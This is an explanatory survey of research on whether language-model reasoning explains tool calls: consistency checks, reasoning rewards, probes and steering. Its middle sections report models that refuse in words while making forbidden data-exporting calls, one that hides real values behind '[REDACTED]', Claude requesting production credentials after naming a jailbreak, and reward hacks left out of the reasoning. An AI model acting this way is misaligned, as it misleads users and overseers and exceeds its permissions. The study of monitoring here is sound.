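Developers can avoid part of the problem by using Blankenstein and colleagues' remedy for bias. A small model, Qwen3-14B, lists the services that can handle the request, and the software picks one of them at random. The model almost never listed an unsuitable service, though it missed about 11 per cent of the suitable ones. Because the software makes the final pick, only the model's judgement of which services are suitable still needs explaining.

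### Stated intentions and actual calls

A less resource-intensive check compares the model's written plan with the call it makes. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a language-model judge a set of labels for this comparison. The examples about Lyon are invented.

| Label | Example |
|---|---|
| Consistent | The model writes that it will call get_forecast for 10 March, and does so |
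| Tool mismatch | It writes that it will call get_forecast, then calls search_web |
| Parameter mismatch | It writes 10 March, then passes 9 March |
| Omission | It writes that it will look up the forecast, then answers from memory |
| Hallucinated action | It searches for hotels in Lyon, which nothing in the conversation explains |

The judge's instructions rule out some false alarms. Stating an intention and carrying it out later in the same turn, after more reasoning, doesn't count as an omission. A call that follows from something earlier in the conversation doesn't count as a hallucinated action, even if the model doesn't announce it.

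Yang and colleagues built these labels to detect distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs, by looking for habits shared by different models in customer service tasks. The judge therefore gives a high score to two models that make the same kind of mismatch, so a high score for alignment doesn't mean that either model does what it announces. The labels would still suit a faithfulness audit that counted each kind of mismatch per thousand calls. With a template such as Detail, a program could do much of the counting by comparing the draft at step 6 with the call.

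Reasoning is faithful only if the call matches the intention stated in it. If the model settles on get_forecast in its reasoning but then calls search_web, something missing from the reasoning changed the outcome. Individual statements in the reasoning might still be true, but the reasoning doesn't explain why the model made this call.

But a rationale can easily match a call without being faithful. Both rationales in the schema-swap example match their calls. A model that copies a tool's name from its reasoning will also produce a matching call, whatever reasons it gave. And if the order of the list had already biased the model towards get_forecast before it wrote anything, that preference could produce both the rationale and the call. A perfect consistency rate would be more informative than the perfect think-before-call rate in *From Language to Action in Arabic*, but it still would not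 show that the thinking was the reason for the call.

### Refusing in words and calling anyway

Cartagena and Teixeira looked for a starker contradiction, in which a model refuses a request in words but carries it out with a tool. In one example from a pharmaceutical setting, a model replied that it had to follow data protection protocols, but it also called one tool to query clinical records and another to export a document, both with forbidden parameters.

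They tested six models from late 2025 and early 2026 in areas such as medicine, finance and law. Most of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model past its safety rules. A run counts as a "GAP" case if the model attempts a forbidden call but its final reply contains a refusal and no personal data. GPT-5.2 produced such cases in 21 per cent of runs with a neutral system prompt and 28 per cent with one that encouraged tool use. The other five models stayed below 10 per cent. A system prompt that told models to check for authorisation first made these cases less common in most models, but 219 remained across all six.

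The rates look worse as a share of refusals, which are what a user sees. Of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals under the prompt that encouraged tool use, 211 (79 per cent) accompanied a forbidden call. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the share was 7.2 per cent. In these cases, someone who read only the reply would have been misled about what the model had done.

These figures are seriously limited as evidence about faithful reasoning, though, because Cartagena and Teixeira scored the refusal in the first message after all the tool calls had finished. Text that comes after a call can't have influenced it, and may not be a claim about it. A model could look up a patient's records, see what they contain and only then decline to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira argue that exploration is an unlikely explanation for the 167 cases with exactly one forbidden call, but a model that looked once and changed course would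 also make exactly one call. Their argument does have some support, because the tools' descriptions stated in advance that the data was sensitive.

Cartagena and Teixeira also examined the reasoning that came before the calls, which is more relevant here, although this analysis was exploratory and used a keyword classifier with an unknown error rate. In 222 of the 254 runs in which Claude attempted something forbidden, it had first acknowledged the risk in its reasoning. They give an example from outside those 254 runs, in which software enforced the rules on tool calls and Claude was asked to play an "evil confidant" who ignores security policy. In its reasoning, Claude identified this as a jailbreak and resolved not to go along with it. It then argued that the tools had their own access controls, which could determine what the user was allowed to see, and it requested four production credentials,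 including a database password. The software blocked the requests.

A consistency check would probably pass this run, because the reasoning ends with a plan to use the tools and the model then uses them. The check would not show whether the point about access controls produced the calls, but both kinds of edit could help to settle that. A researcher could delete the point from the reasoning, or state in the system prompt that the tools have no access controls, and see whether Claude still requested the credentials. If the requests continued at the same rate, that would suggest the stated reason did not produce them.

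Some GPT-5.2 runs had another kind of mismatch. The model replaced sensitive values, such as social security numbers, with "[REDACTED]" in its text but included the real values in the arguments of its calls. A monitor that read only the text would have missed them.

### How visible reasoning is changing

Results from these tests apply only to the model tested, and newer models may depend less on what they write. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) concerns monitorability, or how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. It tracks two abilities relevant to monitorability: how well a model reasons without writing a chain of thought, and how far it can control what its chain of thought looks like, which is called controllability.

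Models that predict text better after their initial training (lower perplexity) reason better without writing anything down, and some architecture changes also improve this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect proxies, but concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

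The two abilities correspond roughly to the two kinds of edit. A model that can choose a tool and work out its arguments without writing anything may make the same call however a researcher edits its reasoning. A model that can control its written reasoning could leave out what influenced its choice, and an edit to the input might reveal the omission. These trends can't replace the tests, because a model may have an ability without using it, but they are a reason to repeat the tests on new models.

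In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their chains of thought, and that more post-training made them worse at it. By November it had found that reinforcement learning can make them better at it. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes tests of frontier models before release. Many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

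Training that acts directly on the reasoning can do particular damage to how well it reflects the model's behaviour. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes a result from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon about reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored. In a small training run that put pressure on the model's thoughts and was not part of any production model, the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a comparable run after Google removed the thoughts from view, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop. The damage may be partly reversible, since *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it.

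### Useful but incomplete

Reasoning doesn't have to contain every cause of a call to be useful for catching bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* describes monitoring the reasoning as potentially far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. Claude's request for the four credentials shows why. In the log, the calls could pass for ordinary maintenance work, but the reasoning before them contains the word "jailbreak". The sentence with that word is enough for a monitor to stop the calls, whether or not the later argument about access controls was sincere.

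However, a clean rationale is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, even though an admission in the reasoning is good evidence that something is. In Google's training run, a monitor that looked only for mentions of hacking in the reasoning would have missed at least 11.2 per cent of the hacks at the start and 36.4 per cent at the end. Detecting this decline required an independent way of recognising the hacks, because the reasoning would not have revealed it.

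*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores reasoning for legibility, meaning whether a person can follow it, and for coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output. It treats faithfulness as a separate matter. The Lyon rationale would score well on both measures because anyone can follow it and it contains everything needed to arrive at get_forecast and 10 March, even though it isn't the whole reason the model got there.

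How much that matters depends on what the developer does next. The rationale is enough for checking that the date is right, but to stop the model switching tools, the developer has to change whatever causes the switch. A developer who believed the rationale might rewrite the description of get_forecast to stress that it accepts dates. This might help, since descriptions do affect which tool the model chooses, but the model could still call search_web the next time someone reordered the schemas.

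## Can training tie the reasoning to the call?

Faithfulness tests examine a model as it is, but a developer who can train the model might try to make its reasoning influence its tool calls. Most reinforcement learning for tool calls is not designed to do this, because it rewards only the call.

### What a reward for correct calls leaves out

A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which a model attempts the same request several times and training compares the attempts with one another:

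advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose a model attempts the question about Lyon five times and earns 1 for a right call and 0 for a wrong one. If four attempts are right, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.5 and the wrong one has −2. Training applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it, including the reasoning. If one right attempt works out the date carefully and another rambles about French weather, training reinforces both equally.

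Training favors careful reasoning only if it makes the right call more likely, because the reasoning then appears more often among the right attempts. If the model would have made the right call anyway, its reasoning can stop affecting the call without being penalized.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues measured how often this happens on 40 puzzle-like tasks without tool calls (*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B with a reward for correct answers and tracked two properties of its reasoning. Causal importance is high if cutting the reasoning short changes the probability of the model's final answer. Sufficiency is high if a second model, given the reasoning with the answer deleted, reaches the same conclusion whether or not it also sees the question. Causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency on 17. Where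 both ended very low, training the model to answer without any reasoning worked about as well.

The effect varies. *PRIOR* (2026) describes models that wrote more reasoning before their first three tool calls at the end of reinforcement learning than at the start. This suggests that longer reasoning tended to lead to right answers, but length alone doesn't show that the models used what they wrote.

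### R2IF's three rewards

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *R2IF*, try to reward the reasoning directly. They trained four small open models on 2,500 single-turn examples from ToolACE. The model must name its chosen function, discuss each argument in turn, and then write the call. Its reward has three parts:

reward = 3 × binary + effectiveness + specification-modification-value

The binary reward is 1 if the output has the required format and the call exactly matches the reference, and 0 otherwise. When no tool suits the request, the model gets a reward of 1 for writing a set refusal phrase.

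The Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness Reward measures whether the reasoning helps a second model, called the student, make the right call:

effectiveness = student's success rate with the reasoning − its success rate without it

Suppose the student gets the Lyon call right 40 per cent of the time on its own. It then reads the first model's reasoning and writes five calls, and four are right. The reward is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. If the reasoning had given tomorrow's date as 9 March and only one of the five calls had been right, the reward would have been 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2.

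The Specification-Modification-Value (SMV) reward looks at each argument separately. For every training example, a language model writes down the format that the schema demands (the specification) and how the user's words have to change to fit it (the modification). A program measures how similar the trained model's reasoning about that argument is to each of these texts, and sets any similarity below a threshold to zero. The third component is 1 if the argument appears in the call. The argument's score is the average of the three. With invented similarities and a threshold of 0.5, the Lyon call might score as follows:

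| Argument | Specification | Modification | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| location | "city and country": 0.81 | add "France" to "Lyon": 0.45, so 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| date | "YYYY-MM-DD": 0.72 | turn "tomorrow" into 2026-03-10: 0.60 | 1 | 0.77 |

The SMV reward is the average over the arguments, 0.69, and the whole attempt earns 3 + 0.4 + 0.69 = 4.09. A call earns SMV reward only if it matches the reference exactly, so the value component is presumably always 1 when the reward is given and can't distinguish good reasoning from bad.

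The weight of 3 means that a right call with poor reasoning still scores higher than a wrong call with good reasoning. But when all five attempts at a request are right, the binary reward cancels out, and the model would learn nothing from the group if that were the only reward. The other two rewards can still separate the attempts, and dividing by the standard deviation scales up even small differences in the reasoning.

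### Are the calls more accurate?

Cheng and colleagues compare R2IF with supervised training on worked examples, training on the binary reward alone, and ToolRL, a rival method. According to *MATCH* (2026), ToolRL gives separate credit for the tool's name, the argument names and the argument values. The table gives overall percentage scores on BFCL's single-turn tasks.

| Model | Untrained | Worked examples | Binary reward | ToolRL | R2IF |
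|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.83 | 47.14 | 56.72 | 54.04 | 54.39 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.68 | 51.76 | 56.74 | 51.44 | 57.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.47 | 67.96 | 70.65 | 71.57 | 72.14 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 37.59 | 56.41 | 64.26 | 66.26 | 72.21 |

The headline gain of 34.62 points is for Llama3.2-3B over its untrained version. The lead over ToolRL, the best competing method for that model, is 5.95 points. For the two larger Qwen models, the lead over the best competing method is at most one point, and Qwen2.5-1.5B did better with the binary reward alone.

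The overall score is an unweighted average of three parts, one of which is refusing when no tool fits. Refusal accounts for almost all of Qwen2.5-1.5B's improvement over its untrained version. The model's refusal score rose from 78.62 to 96.17, while its score on requests written for the benchmark fell slightly, from 30.75 to 29.38. Llama3.2-3B improved on all three parts.

Even the 5.95 points may overstate how much the reasoning rewards contribute. R2IF begins with a round of supervised training, and Cheng and colleagues do not say whether the models trained with ToolRL and the binary reward did too. Without the supervised round, R2IF scored 66.00 with Llama3.2-3B and 68.91 with Qwen2.5-7B, below ToolRL in both cases.

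Removing one reward at a time is a fairer test, since everything else stays the same. For Llama3.2-3B, the score dropped by 3.86 points without the effectiveness reward and by 2.95 without SMV. For Qwen2.5-7B, the drops were only 0.30 and 0.15 points, small enough to be noise. Cheng and colleagues also added both reasoning rewards to ToolRL's own reward. This raised Qwen2.5-3B's BFCL score by 5.70 points but Llama3.2-3B's by only 0.47. On ACEBench, another tool-call benchmark, Llama instead gained 8.27 points and Qwen lost 0.10. The reasoning rewards seem to help accuracy in some combinations, but it is hard to predict which.

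Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their main tests cover only single-turn tasks. In a multi-turn trial with 50 tasks, Llama3.2-3B succeeded on five after R2IF training and two after ToolRL training. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded on eight with either method.

### Whose call does the reasoning explain?

Cheng and colleagues also average the effectiveness reward over a benchmark to measure interpretability. After R2IF training, Llama3.2-3B scored 0.05 on BFCL, so reading its reasoning raised the student's success rate by five percentage points. Every rival method scored below zero. On ACEBench, however, R2IF averaged −0.28. Its reasoning did less harm than that of the model's other versions, but the student still did much better without it.

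This comparison favours R2IF, because the measure is the same quantity that R2IF rewards, calculated with the same student, a version of Llama3.2-3B. When Cheng and colleagues tried Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B as the student, both refused almost every request, even those that needed a tool. The rankings changed little when they varied the sampling settings, but they did not report a comparison with a second working student.

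A more basic problem is that the effectiveness reward measures the student's p(y | x, T, r), while faithfulness depends on the trained model's. Suppose the trained model picks get_forecast because it comes first in the tool list, then writes a clear paragraph about dates. If the student makes the right call more often after reading that paragraph, the trained model receives the reward even though the paragraph played no part in the trained model's choice.

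The student may not need to follow the reasoning either, since it can often copy the call from the text, as in ToolGT's filter. Yu and colleagues delete the answer before their second model reads the reasoning, but R2IF does not. R2IF's reward is otherwise close to their sufficiency measure, which they keep separate from causal importance for this reason.

Results from Yu and colleagues give R2IF's approach some indirect support. When they added either of their measures to the reward, the other generally rose too, and accuracy held up. Teaching a model to write reasoning that others can use may therefore also teach it to use that reasoning itself. Llama3.2-3B is the most promising case because it shares its origins with the student, so text that helps one might well help the other. Nobody seems to have run a reasoning-edit test on an R2IF model to check this.

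A method for training this kind of dependence already exists, and Cheng and colleagues used it, but only on the student. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, break a model's reasoning during training, for instance by changing a plus to a minus, and penalise the model if its answer stays the same. With r for the original reasoning and r′ for the broken version, they minimise

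loss = task loss − λ · KL(p(y | x, r) ‖ p(y | x, r′))

where KL measures how far apart the two distributions of answers are and λ sets how much that counts. On school mathematics problems, ordinary training produced a model that changed 22.4 per cent of its correct answers when its reasoning was broken. With the penalty, the figure was 85.1 per cent, and accuracy was only 0.8 points lower. Akter and colleagues did not test tool calls.

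The penalty has a drawback for tool calls, because a model that depends on its reasoning will also act on mistakes in it. If it wrote 9 March by mistake, it would be less likely to recover the right date from the scaffold. The formula also rewards any change in the answer, even one unrelated to the edit. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) shows why this matters in a robot whose training was meant to strengthen the link between reasoning and action. The robot's actions depended on the presence of sensible text, but hardly on what the text told it to do. Replacing its reasoning with gibberish changed the gripper's command in 22.2 per cent of cases, while reversing the stated action changed it in only 18.8 per cent and did not move the arm in the intended direction.

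The SMV reward is further from measuring faithfulness. It scores reasoning by its resemblance to a reference text, which was written by a model given the correct call, as with ToolGT. A trained model that would already output the right date can earn the reward by adding a phrase about the format. The added phrase makes the reasoning more plausible and probably more useful to a developer looking for a formatting bug. The specification's wording also comes straight from the schema, so a reader can check it. But the reward covers only arguments, so it can't help explain why the model chose get_forecast over search_web. Training models to predict their own behaviour addresses that problem more directly.

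Eight people also rated the reasoning of Llama3.2-3B on five tasks each. R2IF averaged 4.78 for faithfulness, apparently out of 5, and ToolRL averaged 2.65. The raters could not see what had produced the calls, so Jacovi and Goldberg's objection applies, and these scores are better read as ratings of plausibility.

### Rewarding the evidence instead

Training can also reward the use of what a call returns, which is easier to check than a model's reasons. *Beyond Correctness* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) examines Search-R1, a search agent trained only on whether its final answers were right. On average over seven benchmarks, 85 per cent of its searches followed from the reasoning just before them, but only 61 per cent of its later reasoning properly used what the search had returned. Rewarding the use of results raised the second figure to 70 per cent and made the answers slightly more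 accurate.

Introducing that reward at the start of training rather than later raised the figure further, to 77 per cent, but lost most of the gain in accuracy. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking. The scores come from models that read the text, so they measure whether the reasoning is consistent with the call, not whether it caused the call.

*CodeV* (Hou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines faithful tool use, for agents that crop images, as making at least one crop that shows an object the question asks about. Its agent, also called CodeV, earns a reward for right answers and a smaller one for useful crops. The judge that scores the crops sees only the question and the tool's output, so persuasive reasoning can't sway it. The table gives the percentage of questions that each agent answered correctly with a faithful crop, with its accuracy in brackets. The HR-Bench tests use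 larger images than V\*.

| Agent | V\* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 49.7 (84.8) | 24.7 (73.1) | 6.7 (69.1) |
| Pixel-Reasoner | 34.1 (79.6) | 20.1 (70.1) | 7.6 (68.5) |
| Thyme | 7.0 (82.7) | 1.0 (76.8) | 1.2 (71.2) |
| CodeV | 68.0 (84.8) | 33.5 (76.1) | 13.3 (71.3) |

CodeV and DeepEyes are equally accurate on V\*, but CodeV's right answers come with a relevant crop much more often than DeepEyes's do. On the largest images, most of CodeV's right answers still come without one.

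A model can also fail to use a relevant crop, so Hou and colleagues masked, replaced or removed every image that the tool returned on V\*. CodeV's reasoning changed in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, compared with 3 to 6 per cent for DeepEyes. CodeV's later tool calls changed in 24 to 51 per cent of cases, and its final answer in only 8 to 10 per cent. Hou and colleagues conclude that CodeV relies on its tools. That seems right for the reasoning and later calls, but the evidence is much weaker for the answer. They explain that the answer changed less because CodeV often switched to another route, such as answering directly.

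*FaithEyes* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) rewards an agent for the share of its calls that run successfully and return a helpful image. If one of four calls fails and another misses the target, the agent earns 0.5. By contrast, *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) reports that a flat bonus for calling a tool made both helpful and harmful calls more common in Qwen2.5-VL.

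FaithEyes also has the model itself judge each image, and puts the verdict and a reason for it into the context before the model continues. The model then has an explicit judgment to respond to in its later reasoning. But the written reasons have a familiar weakness, because the ones in the training examples came from a larger model that was given the verdict in advance and told not to mention the hint.

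With a 7-billion-parameter model, FaithEyes reached faithfulness ratios of 86.7 per cent on V\*, 76.2 per cent on HR-Bench 4K and 53.1 per cent on HR-Bench 8K, even when the software kept the images that the model had judged unhelpful. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table, because they count only correct answers for which the agent produced an image. An agent that answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, uses a crop for 40 of those and finds the target in 36 would score 36 per cent by CodeV's measure and 90 per cent by FaithEyes'. Wang and colleagues also tested CodeV by FaithEyes' measure, and FaithEyes scored 1.6 to 41 points higher.

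Both parts of the method contributed. On HR-Bench 8K, the ratio fell from 53.1 per cent to 15.7 per cent without the verdicts in the context, to 9.8 per cent when the reward ignored helpfulness, and to 4.6 per cent with both changes. When the tool reward was tied to a correct final answer, up to 18 per cent of the agent's calls failed to run during training, and the agent eventually stopped using tools.

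Wang and colleagues measured attention, the weight that a model gives to each part of its context, rather than repeating CodeV's test of tampering with the images. They found that the verdicts shifted attention towards helpful images and away from unhelpful ones. They caution that this does not show the answer depends strongly on the images, which still received far less attention than the text.

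## What inside the model decides whether to call a tool?

The hidden states that a model computes while reading a prompt may already contain information about the call it is about to make. Researchers have used them to study both whether the model needs a tool for the task and whether it is going to call one. These can differ, since a model that can multiply 235 by 48 on its own may still call a calculator. All the work on hidden states uses open models.

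### Does the model need the tool?

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a benchmark that determines separately for each model which tasks need a tool. It has 18 simulated environments that test calculation, knowledge and step-by-step execution, each at three levels of difficulty. An easy knowledge task asks for the capital of France, and a hard one asks about an invented place that appears in no training data. Each model first answers every task without tools, and the tasks it fails are labelled as needing a tool for that model. Qwen3-1.7B solved 37 per cent of the easy test tasks alone and Qwen3-32B solved 83 per cent, so the same task often has different labels for different models.

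Without instructions in the prompt on how often to use tools, the six models called them too readily. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling a model that tools were expensive reduced both necessary and unnecessary calls. For Qwen3-4B, the loss in accuracy per avoided call was about two and a half times as large on hard tasks as on easy ones.

Telling models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting affected different models very differently. Qwen3-14B's total calls fell from 2,211 to 1,589, but its accuracy fell only from 93.7 to 92.0 per cent. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 79.5 to 31.2 per cent, and Llama-3.3-70B's from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent. The Llama models described the calls they intended to make but almost never wrote a valid one, so they seem to have had trouble producing calls more than they misjudged whether they needed a tool.

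Sun and colleagues then trained a probe on the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used 900 tasks for training and 2,250 for testing. The probe predicted the need label with an AUROC of 0.89 for Qwen3-1.7B and up to 0.96 for Qwen3-14B. It reached 0.93 for Llama-3.1-8B, whose tool use had collapsed when it reasoned first.

Their method, Probe&Prefill, uses this prediction to choose how the model's reply begins. If the probe's estimate of need is below a threshold, the software writes "I can solve this directly without using a tool". Otherwise, it writes that the model needs a tool. The model then continues the reply. With the threshold at 0.5, the models on average made 38 per cent fewer calls and lost 1.7 percentage points of accuracy. The change in accuracy ranged from a loss of 9.8 points for Llama-3.1-8B to a gain of 5.2 for Llama-3.3-70B.

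The probe was also a better guide than the model's own statements. In a test on Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues replaced only the probe, using the model's yes-or-no answer to whether it could solve the task alone. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4 per cent with the probe and 87.1 per cent with the model's answer. The comparison somewhat favours the probe, which was trained on 900 labelled examples.

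A probe can't establish the claim in the paper's title, that models "already know" when to call tools. The probe might pick up signs that a task looks hard, such as long numbers, whether or not the model uses them to judge its own ability. It still separates tasks within a single level of difficulty, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91 on medium tasks, but each level mixes 15 kinds of task, and recognising the kind may be enough to do well. Sun and colleagues trained a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones, and it gave slightly worse results at similar numbers of calls. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out surface cues. When they applied the original probe for Qwen3-4B to six sets of search questions without retraining it, its AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.80.

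Surface cues are an even bigger concern when every model gets the same labels, because those labels depend only on the request. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used such labels and reported AUROCs above 0.99 for small Qwen2.5 models, but the models failed to call a tool in more than 80 per cent of the cases that needed one. A classifier that read only the request might predict these labels just as well.

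### A needed tool may not help

A model can need a tool and still gain nothing from calling it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu and colleagues therefore separate need from utility (the score with the tool minus s_NT(x), the score without it), and add affordability, which is whether the gain from a call justifies its cost. Since no score exceeds 1,

utility ≤ 1 − s_NT(x)

A tool call can't help a model that already answers perfectly, and it doesn't always help a model that fails without one. For example, Llama-3.2-3B scored 14 per cent on word problems with large numbers when Wu and colleagues limited it to calling a calculator on 20 per cent of them. When it could call freely, it used the calculator on 97 per cent of the problems and scored 2 per cent, because it often failed to work the calculator into its solution.

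Stronger models could also gain from choosing better when to search. When GPT-5.5 described people, places and other entities, it scored 0.85 without web search, 0.86 with search on every question, and 0.85 when it chose for itself and searched on 32 per cent. Taking the better of the answers with and without search for each question would have scored 0.94. This overstates the achievable gain, because it picks answers in hindsight and because GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so some of the apparent gain is luck.

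If a developer can allow only K calls, the best policy is to use them on the K tasks with the largest positive utility. Wu and colleagues trained probes to rank tasks by need and by utility. When calls were limited to 40 per cent of questions, Qwen3-30B scored 0.74 on the entity task if the software kept the model's first calls up to the limit, and 0.78 if the need probe allocated them. However, the probe could rank all the tasks first, which the model could not. The utility probes gave only small and inconsistent improvements. This makes sense, since the hidden state before a search can contain information about what the model knows but not about what the search will return.

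A need probe can therefore lead to harmful tool calls. Without the probe, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B used the calculator on 5 per cent of the word problems and scored 0.51. When the probe determined the calls, the model used the calculator on 43 per cent and its score fell to 0.43.

### Recognising need and acting on it

In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) asked where the mismatch between needing a tool and calling one arises. They had four models attempt each question ten times without tools, and counted a model as needing the tool for that question if it failed even once. They then gave each model a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of factual reliability. The table shows the percentage of questions on which each model made the wrong choice about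 using the tool.

| Model | Arithmetic: needed, not called | Arithmetic: called, not needed | TruthfulQA: needed, not called | TruthfulQA: called, not needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 3.5 | 38.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 14.5 | 12.0 | 18.7 | 23.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.1 | 8.4 | 15.9 | 14.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 15.0 | 20.1 | 12.7 |

The total mismatch ranged from 26.5 to 54.0 per cent on arithmetic and from 30.8 to 41.8 per cent on TruthfulQA. Qwen3-8B overused the calculator but underused search, so a general tendency to call tools too often or too rarely does not explain the mismatch.

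These figures partly reflect a strict definition of need. A model that gets a sum right nine times out of ten counts as needing the calculator, so answering directly counts as a mistake. On arithmetic, the share of problems counted as needing a tool rose from 26.2 per cent with five attempts to 34.7 per cent with fifteen.

Cheng and colleagues describe a call as the result of two stages:

request → recognition of need → action

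They trained one probe to predict whether a tool was needed and another to predict whether the model would call one. The action probe worked well at almost every layer. The need probe worked well on arithmetic but less well on TruthfulQA, where it is hard to tell from a question's wording how difficult it is. They then traced each question through the two stages, treating the need probe's prediction at the last layer as the model's recognition. In most of the mismatches, the probe had correctly predicted whether a tool was needed, but the model had done the opposite. The probe was confident in many of these cases.

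Cheng and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap". In support, they compare the directions of the two probes. Each probe has a weight vector, w_need or w_act, that points towards "needed" or "will call" in the space of hidden states. The cosine of the angle between them is

cos θ = (w_need · w_act) ÷ (‖w_need‖ ‖w_act‖)

A cosine of 1 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. In the middle layers of the Qwen models, the vectors partly aligned on arithmetic, but at the last token in the late layers, where the model computes its first output token, they were almost at right angles. For Llama-3.1-70B, the cosines at the final layer were −0.018 on arithmetic and 0.026 on TruthfulQA.

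The right angle between the probes is weaker evidence than it seems. Two random vectors with 8,192 entries, the size of Llama-3.1-70B's hidden state, typically have a cosine of about 0.01 or −0.01, so any two unrelated probes would be nearly at right angles. The probes were also trained on labels that were only loosely related, whether the model needed the tool and whether it called it. Qwen3-8B used the calculator on 76 per cent of the problems where it needed one and on 45 per cent of those where it didn't. Probes trained on such labels would probably point in different directions even if the model had no internal sense of need.

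A bigger difficulty is that the need probe may have decoded information that the model never uses. In that case, the model never recognized the need for a tool, so it didn't fail to act on that recognition.

Steering can test whether a direction affects the model's decision. Cheng and colleagues tried several strengths of steering along the action direction and corrected between 66.2 and 100 per cent of the wrong choices. They did not steer along the need direction because, they argue, no output directly reveals what a model recognises, and they describe the evidence for the need probe as correlational. Researchers could still add the need vector and count tool calls. If the number didn't change, that would suggest the model doesn't use this signal when it decides.

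Asking a model whether it needs a tool cannot replace a probe. Cheng and colleagues asked models this before they answered each question, and Llama-3.1-8B said no for every question in TruthfulQA. Asking also changed between 18 and 49 per cent of the models' decisions about whether to call a tool.

A developer can use the signal whether or not the model does. Cheng and colleagues had software force a tool call when the need probe predicted that one was needed and block it otherwise. Qwen3-8B's mismatch fell from 41.6 to 9.4 per cent on new arithmetic problems, but only from 30.5 to 19.9 per cent on new TruthfulQA questions.

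### Changing one verb

Gong and colleagues start from the tool call and trace back to what produces it. Their prompts give Qwen3-8B one tool, write_file, and a programming task. In one pair, the prompts differ only in whether the user asks the model to "save" a function body in a file or to "explore" it. The model calls the tool for the five action verbs (add, build, complete, save and write) and answers in prose for the five analysis verbs (discuss, explore, inspect, review and study). They used 300 pairs to find the mechanism and 200 to test it.

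To find where the verb takes effect, they used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another:

1. Run the model on the "save" prompt and store its hidden states.
2. Run it on the "explore" prompt, but at one layer and one token, replace the hidden state with the stored one.
3. Let the remaining layers compute as usual, and check whether the first output token is now the marker that opens a call.

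If the marker appears, the copied state carries enough information to change the decision. Patching worked at the verb in early layers and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. At layer 24 of 36, patching only the last token produced a call on all 200 held-out analysis prompts.

A whole hidden state also carries information about the particular task, so Gong and colleagues averaged the differences over the 300 training pairs:

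μ_Δ = (1/300) Σᵢ [h₂₄(action promptᵢ) − h₂₄(analysis promptᵢ)]

Here h₂₄ is the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer 24. Averaging over the pairs leaves mostly what they have in common. The result is called the tool-call vector.

They tested the vector by adding it to analysis prompts and subtracting it from action prompts, and measured the effect on the marker's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. Write z_act and z_an for the average logits on the unaltered action and analysis prompts. Then

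sufficiency = (z_an after adding − z_an) ÷ (z_act − z_an)

necessity = (z_act − z_act after subtracting) ÷ (z_act − z_an)

A score of 1 means that the vector closed the whole gap between the two kinds of prompt. Adding it on held-out analysis prompts raised the logit from 25.11 to 32.50, a score of 1.03, and all of these prompts then produced a call. Subtracting it on action prompts lowered the logit from 32.28 to 24.80, a score of 1.04, and none of them produced a call.

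"Necessity" slightly overstates the second test, which pushes the state towards the analysis side but doesn't show that calls always depend on this direction. Another experiment gives better evidence that the vector lies on the path to the decision. In layers 20 to 23, Gong and colleagues swapped the outputs of the MLP blocks (the parts of each layer that process one token position at a time) between the two prompts of each pair. Calls on analysis prompts rose from 3 to 95 per cent. When they restored only the part of the layer-24 state along the tool-call vector, calls fell to zero. When they restored everything except that part, calls stayed high, at 99.5 per cent.

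A single vector can control whether the model calls a tool, even though many connections inside the model compute that decision. When Gong and colleagues searched for these connections, they had to keep 100,000 to recover 81 per cent of the contrast between the prompts.

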